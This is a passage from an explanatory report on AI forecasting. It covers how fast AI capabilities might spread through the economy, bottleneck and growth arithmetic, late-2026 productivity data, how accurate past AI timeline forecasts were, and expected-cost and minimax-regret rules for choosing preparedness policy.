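Simply waiting may not show soon enough whether an explosion is coming. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer, who saw every improvement as it arrived, would need to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with 95% reliability. If each improvement added 1%, the observer would need to see 130 of them, which would take about 6.6 months and leave some ten months before the infinite point. With improvements that each doubled A, the observer would need nine, which would take about 17 months and leave less than two. Real observers see far less and also have to work out how much of any acceleration comes from chips. Chan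 and colleagues say that better estimates of r require data on how companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running automated researchers.

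## How quickly new AI capabilities would change the economy and society

An explosion in AI software would begin on the computers of a few companies and would change the wider economy only after customers, managers, regulators and builders acted. Better software doesn't necessarily make any of them act faster, so people who agree about when AGI will arrive can disagree by decades about when it will affect wages or growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the unknowns behind these forecasts: how fast AI improves, how fast businesses take it up, how well it can replace people, and how well firms and workers adapt.

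### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't imply a small effect. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the resulting change in working practices, organisations and laws. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so faster research directly shortens only invention.

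Electricity is their main precedent. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but American productivity figures showed little benefit for nearly forty years. Narayanan explained why in an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly. Early adopters replaced a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the rest of the building as it was, including the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, so they saved little. The big gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor in the order of production. Managers also had to learn, mostly by trial and error, how to hire, train and supervise people in the new layout.

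Today's organisations face obstacles that a factory owner in 1900 did not. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. They also warn that competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If AI lets one side in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the other side has to answer them, and both clients may pay as much as before. Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discuss other features of the legal profession that hinder dramatic savings.

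Safety concerns also slow adoption. Prospect magazine's account of the argument mentions that AI for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has often failed in real hospitals. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because real roads kept producing unusual situations. Where a mistake can kill someone, regulators want evidence from real-world use, which takes time to collect however capable the system is.

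Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many limits on its use, such as medical licensing, lie outside the software. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities making the same point about growth, that technology which speeds up its own improvement does not also speed up its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is therefore some evidence against them, though it came from inside an AI company, where they would expect change to come first.

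Sarma and colleagues call people with this view "economic sceptics". These sceptics may expect AGI soon, but they don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. The expert panel gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040, so many of its members evidently expect the transformation sooner.

The argument does not apply to deliberate harm. In their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker can use AI without the slow work of reorganising a company first.

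### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, whereas electricians had to wire each building. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but say that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cited an early estimate that people used generative AI in 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

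The ChatGPT example also supports the case for faster change. When GPT-5 began switching between models automatically, use of thinking models rose sharply, although users had not changed their habits. A software company can sometimes remove an obstacle for every customer at once, which no supplier of electric motors could do.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens disputes the measures of adoption used by those who expect slow change, and points out that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer. Vinsel (2026) replies in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking it up "in the most normal way imaginable". Much of this dispute is about what to count, because adoption looks faster when measured by the number of people who have tried AI than by the hours of work it has changed.

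A stronger reply is that capable AI could help companies adopt it. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent might rewrite a company's software, train its staff and draft its application to a regulator. Some researchers predict "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that would do a job using the same email and documents as a person, so the employer would not have to reorganise first. Because these workers would have general skills, each trade would not need a separate product. *Lab vs. Life*, which compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, considers how such skills might shorten the cycle of developing and adopting products.

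New companies could also speed up the change. A firm founded around AI has no old departments to rebuild, and low costs would let it take customers from older firms. This could happen quickly in translation or advertising, but a start-up cannot easily replace a hospital or an electricity network.

AI companies still send people to help customers adopt AI. OpenAI's engineers work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit AI into their operations. If AI agents took over that work, the argument that AI will change the economy and society slowly would be much weaker.

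Programming is the best test so far, because AI is most advanced there and programmers have adopted it unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that the evidence already refutes the idea of a capability threshold beyond which AI replaces the profession. Narayanan, quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely, and people to keep the "interstitial" work between such tasks, including deciding what to do next. He thinks people will be reluctant to hand over this work because of unforeseen dangers. He may be right, but this is a prediction about what managers will tolerate, and AI agents already decide many of their own next steps.

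### How the slowest work limits the whole

Suppose that a share s of the work, measured in hours, cannot go any faster, and AI does the rest k times as fast. A job that used to take one hour now takes s + (1−s)/k hours, so the whole runs

1 / (s + (1−s)/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share that cannot speed up | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest is instant |
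|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI does 80% of the work 100 times as fast and the other 20% stays at its old speed, the whole runs 4.8 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this only to 4.98, while halving the slow share to 10% raises it to 9.2. AI learning to do new kinds of work therefore matters more for the economy than AI getting faster at work it already does.

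The formula can overstate the gains from AI because it assumes that people whose work AI takes over can move to the work that remains. If a hospital's paperwork becomes instant but its clerks cannot become nurses, the hospital treats hardly any more patients. The formula can also understate the gains because it assumes that customers keep buying the same mix of things. In practice they can buy more of what has become cheap, though cheaper software cannot replace goods such as housing.

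The slow share varies by field. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports work by Alex Imas and co-authors, according to which scientific output would double in some fields and rise 15-fold in computer science and statistics if AI took over the nonphysical work of research. If AI's part takes almost no time, the formula gives a slow share of one half for the first group and about 7% for the second.

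Imas and his co-authors think the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on both when AI can do individual tasks competently and when it can coordinate work within a firm. Coordination may matter more than its share of today's working hours suggests, because once AI does the separate tasks, much of the remaining time goes into passing work between people, checking it and agreeing what to do with it.

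### What explosive growth would require

Economists who write about explosive growth often mean about 30% a year, more than ten times the usual rate in rich countries. A 4.8-fold gain in output would sustain that rate for six years. If the same gain took 20 years to spread, it would add about 8% a year to growth, and over 40 years it would add about 4%. Bottlenecks limit the size of the gain, while the speed of diffusion determines how many years it takes. Even a brief period of explosive growth would require both weak bottlenecks and fast diffusion. For it to last, the share of work that AI does not speed up would have to keep falling towards zero, which would take robots as well as software.

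Models that predict lasting explosive growth usually add reinvestment. Suppose machines can do all work, including building more machines. A shortage of workers then no longer holds production back, and in the simplest version the economy grows at the rate

g = ia − d

where i is the share of output that people invest in machines, a is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the fraction of machines that wears out each year. In a rich economy today, a dollar of capital goes with very roughly 33 cents of output a year. Investing 20% of output with 5% wear gives growth of less than 2%. To reach 30%, people could invest half of everything they produce in machines that each generate 70% of their own cost every year. AI chips might manage that if they did the work of well-paid professionals, but power stations and mines probably would not, and the chips need both.

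This calculation is only an illustration. Epoch AI's GATE is a much fuller model that combines a forecast of AI capabilities with a macroeconomic model of automation. The results of any such model depend heavily on whether AI can eventually do all work or only some of it.

Anthropic's recent economic scenarios, which it built from estimates of how using AI affects jobs, all have annual growth below 30%. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) reports growth of 2.4% in the "modest" scenario, 5.4% in the "substantial" one and 15.4% in the "extreme" one. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 12% overall and 18% among people who do cognitive work.

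Growth in the substantial scenario is close to American growth in the late 1990s, which reached about 5% with help from the internet. The Bennett School compares the extreme scenario with China's rise over a quarter of a century, but the scenario's growth rate of 15.4% is faster. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year and doubled about every seven years, whereas an economy growing at 15.4% would double in less than five.

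The Bennett School of Public Policy also objects that most economic studies of AI estimate how much more people could produce but rarely address what the extra output would be for. This objection seems weak for the first few years of fast growth, since many people need better housing and care. It becomes stronger if AI mainly produces more text and code, because customers may soon have enough of both.

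### The American economy in late 2026

Productivity figures so far fit slow change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December it raised the figure to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026), close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but single quarters are a poor guide. The 2020 peak, for example, came as businesses reopened after lockdowns.

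Productivity has grown faster since the end of 2019 (2.3% a year) than in the previous business cycle (1.5%), but AI is probably not the main reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The paper finds some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole. The staff finished most of the analysis in June, so the paper barely covers the newest agents. They expect large and lasting effects on productivity later.

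Business output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, while hours worked did not change, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Investment in AI infrastructure probably contributed to this growth. Carollo and colleagues found that the investment boom also raised the prices of memory chips and software enough to increase headline inflation. Building a data centre adds to measured output, apart from any imported equipment, even if no customer ever uses it productively. Strong output growth is therefore partly evidence of how much investors expect from AI, but much weaker evidence that AI is making other industries more productive.

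Labour's share of business output is the strongest apparent sign of automation. In the third quarter it fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI that replaced workers would lower the share, but it was already low before ChatGPT, and it falls whenever pay rises more slowly than output per hour. In that quarter, hourly pay grew at an annual rate of 2.8% and productivity at 4.9%.

Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own staff's work suggest one reason the effects are still small. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for them. They tested AI on jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. In Hong's November results, Fable 5.2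 met 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but neither met the standard for employees on any task.

Even meeting 82% of requirements would save less time than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that the unmet 18% took 18% of the working time (s = 0.18) and that checking the rest took a fifth as long as doing it (k = 5). The work would then go 2.9 times as fast, or 5.6 times as fast if no checking were needed. If employees stopped trusting the results and redid the work, they would save nothing.

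### Observations that would favour each side

When people from the *AI 2027* project asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. The economic figures so far match that forecast. But most people who expect fast change think it will begin once AI is considerably more capable, so they would also have predicted ordinary productivity growth in 2026.

Productivity figures may be weak even when companies are adopting AI rapidly. Companies spend money and staff time on reorganising before they see any benefit, so measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it rises. Economists call this the productivity J-curve.

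Job losses are a poor test too, because recessions also cause them. The Carnegie Endowment separates when AI will do many work tasks reliably from how fast new jobs will appear. It places the investor Marc Andreessen among the optimists, who expect strong job creation, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the alarmed. Low unemployment could therefore mean that AI is spreading slowly, or that it is spreading fast and the optimists are right about jobs.

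Better evidence of fast change would be productivity growth of 4% or more a year, for several years, in industries that use AI but do not build it. Shorter delays between a model's release and its routine use in ordinary firms would also be evidence, especially if AI agents handled the installation. A third sign would be companies founded around AI taking large shares of established markets within a year or two.

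The case for slow change would be strongest if AI began to meet Epoch's standard for employees across many kinds of work and productivity still grew by only about 2% a year. AI's effects could be small today because it is unreliable or because organisations are slow to change. If reliable AI were widely available and the effects stayed small for several years, slow organisations would be the more likely cause.

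## How accurate past forecasts have been

Since 1950, people have published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show some of the ways forecasters go wrong. Hundreds of people have also made short-range AI forecasts since 2022 that researchers have scored.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 published predictions, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if they gave one with 50% probability.

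Predictions of when AI would arrive varied widely, often by fifty years. Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

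That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by type of forecaster.

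| Forecasters | Share placing AI 10–25 years away | Share placing it more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Futurists and people who had chosen to work on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, though the data are sparse. Neither version of the analysis shows which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

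The preference for dates about twenty years away partly survived the correction. One explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and late enough that nobody will check the forecast during the forecaster's career. The failed predictions add little support for this explanation, because they were bound to include short waits. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away.

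Public predictions are also a biased sample of opinion. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie polled in the 1970s correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but the database appears to count his whole poll as one prediction.

The large surveys of AI researchers now give a wait within the range that forecasters commonly predict. The pooled date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, so the wait shrank by 21 years while only seven passed. If respondents had simply been naming a comfortable distance, their answers would not have changed that much.

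Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not confirm the law.

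### Vinge's deadline of 2023

In 1993 Vinge wrote that within thirty years, by 2023, people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". He was predicting that people would be able to build such a mind by then, not that they would have built one.

Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. On the ordinary meaning of those words, he was wrong. The best public model in 2023, GPT-4, could reliably do only software tasks that take a person a few minutes. No company could have built a superhuman intelligence that year, however much it spent, because developers still had to find better training methods and buy far more chips. Someone might argue that the means already existed because today's systems use the same kinds of chips and neural networks, but the prediction could hardly fail if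 existing means included inventions that nobody had made yet.

Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that has held up so far. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, his thirty-year forecast will have been off by only a few years, closer than almost anyone else's from that time.

### What the researcher surveys got right in 2016 and wrong in 2022

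The surveys of AI researchers also ask about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded the forecasts for 32 of them. By 2023, the median dates from the 2016 survey had proved too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been sure it would do by then. They correctly dated the history essay to 2023.

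The 2022 survey used the same questions, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Within about a year, AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecasts and none later. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, but it had done so in 2019.

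The count of nine milestones early and none late exaggerates the error. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so the only errors Alexander could have found when he graded the forecasts were milestones met early. The five milestones that ChatGPT met are better evidence, because researchers' forecasts were off by years when those milestones were only three months away.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. If they had done only that, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas firm views about dates would have produced no change. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

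### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

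| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the four probabilities favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single result, which favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

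The experts' lead disappears across all 38 questions, where the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend.

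These forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, 421 people with a strong interest in AI answered a forecasting survey. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what actually happened.

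| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
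| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with some too high and others too low. Some respondents had an advantage because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Respondents did worse on events outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, even though most people in the field would have called them optimists. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating to "high" for AI helping people make biological or similar weapons, but it did.

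Less enthusiastic forecasters did worse over the following year. In 2025, the expert panel's median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Todd reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

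In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd, who is on the panel, also scored his own five formal forecasts, and two missed because he expected much slower progress than occurred.

He gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply to other people too. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace did not last. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When few problems have been solved, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb very quickly.

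Todd published in October, when many of the forecasts still had months or years to run, so his results have the same bias as the nine-to-nil score. AI could already have exceeded a forecast for December 2026 but could not yet have fallen short of it. The bias does not explain the size of the misses. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and the bias does not affect that result.

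### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one of them. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert said 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% by 2040, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

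The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) were bolder, even though their question was stricter, requiring AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. They gave this a 26.5% chance before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind much later, in about 2054. He himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

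On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved the problem. The system proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which had been an open question for about ninety years, and OpenAI published a computer-checkable version of the proof. Howlett reported in *Scientific American* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). In November, two mathematicians released another proof, made with extensive help from AI. Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) how this proof does not need the outside force on the fluid that OpenAI's proof relies on.

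The panel's question still has no official answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the earliest possible date is late 2028. The process took about seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. The panel's question for 2027 will therefore resolve as "no" even though AI solved the problem in 2026, and the question for 2030 could resolve as "yes" or "no".

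Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, had noticed this rule. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His figure for 2030 was twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at the start of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. A different company found the solution about twenty months after Hassabis's comment.

The panel's median expert gave the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040, so the proof in 2026 is consistent with that forecast. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs. Lower scores are better.

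- A forecast of 81% scores 0.04.
- A forecast of 60% scores 0.16.
- A coin flip scores 0.25.
- A forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

The timing was more of a surprise. Because the prize requires a two-year wait, a forecast of 20% by 2030 means roughly a 20% chance that somebody publishes a solution by the end of 2028, or about 6% a year if spread evenly over those three and a half years. But even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, events given a 6% chance happen about once in every 16 cases. The panel has answered many questions, so anyone who searches its record for forecasts that look bad in hindsight will find some.

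A run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance. If a forecaster's medians are unbiased, each result is equally likely to fall above or below the forecast. The chance that five independent results all fall above is 1 in 32, and for ten it is 1 in 1,024. These results are not independent, because one good model can exceed five forecasts in a week, so the true odds are much less extreme.

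Repeated misses over several years are therefore more convincing than a long list of misses from one year. For a decade, researchers have underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 2016 they thought AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they said 2037. Even Ajeya Cotra, who had followed the field closely, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by the summer she had thought this prediction was clearly wrong, though the case turned out to be more ambiguous. Forecasters had time to learn from each of these surprises but mostly adjusted their forecasts too little.

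### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known misses in the other direction come from famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had graded five predictions by August 2026 and marked four wrong. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code. Geoffrey Hinton had claimed earlier that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad.

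The site picks "the loudest" predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders are in general. Some predictions also missed by more than others. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so Amodei's date was perhaps a year too early, at least for his own industry. Musk's claim had still not come true a year after its deadline.

Forecasters also tend to overestimate measures other than benchmarks. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, analysed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Entrants had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Since then, forecasters have underestimated revenue.

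*AI 2027* has missed in both directions. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and its forecasters moved their dates later. Progress sped up in 2026, and they moved the dates earlier again, returning to 2027 in November. Todd estimates the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also put rival companies three to nine months behind the leader, while the lead among American companies was more like zero to two months, according to a passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog.

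Revising forecasts in both directions is a good sign, but the size of the revisions is less reassuring. Between August and November, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from late 2028 to 2027. If three months of news can change a forecast by a year or more, plans shouldn't rely on it being accurate to within a few months.

### From benchmark scores to the date of a singularity

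The only singularity forecasts that anyone has scored are those whose deadlines have passed. There is only weak evidence for trusting the long-range dates of people whose short-range forecasts were accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. In the survey for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

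People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about whether a high score means AI is close to doing real jobs, so even years of perfect benchmark forecasts from both might not settle the dispute.

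Experts are also unusually poorly suited to predicting when a singularity will happen. Armstrong and Sotala list conditions under which expert judgement tends to fail, including two that apply here: the problem occurs only once, and experts lack feedback. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of question.

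The record supports moving some dates earlier but doesn't establish by how much. In the most extreme miss, Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94% after about thirteen months, roughly four years ahead of his forecast. The panel's conditional median for AGI is 2050. If long-range forecasts are too late by the same number of years, the corrected date is 2046. If they overestimate the wait by the same proportion, the 24 years shrink to about five, and the date is 2031. The record doesn't show which correction is better, and either could be wrong if the later steps, such as reliable work outside tests, are harder than they look.

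The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

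## How to choose a policy when the date is unknown

AGI may arrive before forecasters agree on a date. Instead of waiting for agreement, a government can compare how each policy would turn out at several possible dates. This requires estimating costs as well as dates, and sometimes the cost estimates are enough to choose a policy while forecasters still disagree about the date.

### An example with three plans

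Suppose a government is choosing between three plans. Under full preparation, it pays now for everything it might need. Under core preparation, it builds a small capability now and expands it if a trigger (an observable event it specified in advance) occurs. Under the third plan, it waits. The costs in the table include what the government spends and the damage it fails to prevent. The numbers are illustrative and the units are arbitrary.

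| Plan | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation now | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Core preparation now, expansion on a trigger | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Waiting | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Full preparation costs nearly the same whenever AGI comes. Core preparation is more expensive if AGI comes early, because the government has to expand it quickly, but cheap if it never needs expanding. Waiting costs a great deal if AGI comes early and nothing if it comes late. No plan is best for every date, so the government needs a rule for choosing among them.

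### Choosing the lowest expected cost

The standard rule in economics is to multiply each plan's cost at each date by the probability of that date, add up the results and pick the plan with the lowest total. One set of probabilities comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% between 2040 and 2065, and 40% later or never. If those periods are the early, middle and late dates, full preparation has an expected cost of 0.2 × 30 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 25 = 26.

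| Chance of early, middle and late arrival | Full preparation | Core preparation | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 27.5 | 29.5 | 66 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% (expert panel) | 26 | 19 | 36 |
| 1%, 9%, 90% | 25.1 | 10.8 | 4.6 |

Each plan is cheapest in one row. Someone who thinks early arrival is as likely as not should prepare fully, and a firm sceptic should wait. Both choices follow from their beliefs about the date, but a government cannot use the arithmetic to decide which belief is right.

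The calculation can still show which disagreements about timing affect the choice of plan. If the chance of middle arrival stays at 40%, core preparation is the cheapest plan for any chance of early arrival from zero to 43%. Two forecasters who put the chance of early arrival at 10% and 40% should therefore choose the same plan, even though they disagree strongly about AI.

### Choosing the smallest maximum regret

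Under a second rule, which needs no probabilities, the government picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. A plan's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for the date that actually occurs. If AGI comes early, for example, waiting costs 100 and the best plan costs 30, so waiting has a regret of 70.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
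| Full preparation now | 0 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Core preparation now, expansion on a trigger | 15 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Waiting | 70 | 25 | 0 | 70 |

Core preparation has the lowest maximum regret, at 15. The rule is suitable when experts cannot agree on the odds, but because it ignores the odds, it can choose an option with a higher expected cost. If the firm sceptic is right, core preparation has an expected cost of 10.8, compared with 4.6 for waiting. The government then pays the extra 6.2 to insure against dates it had little reason to fear.

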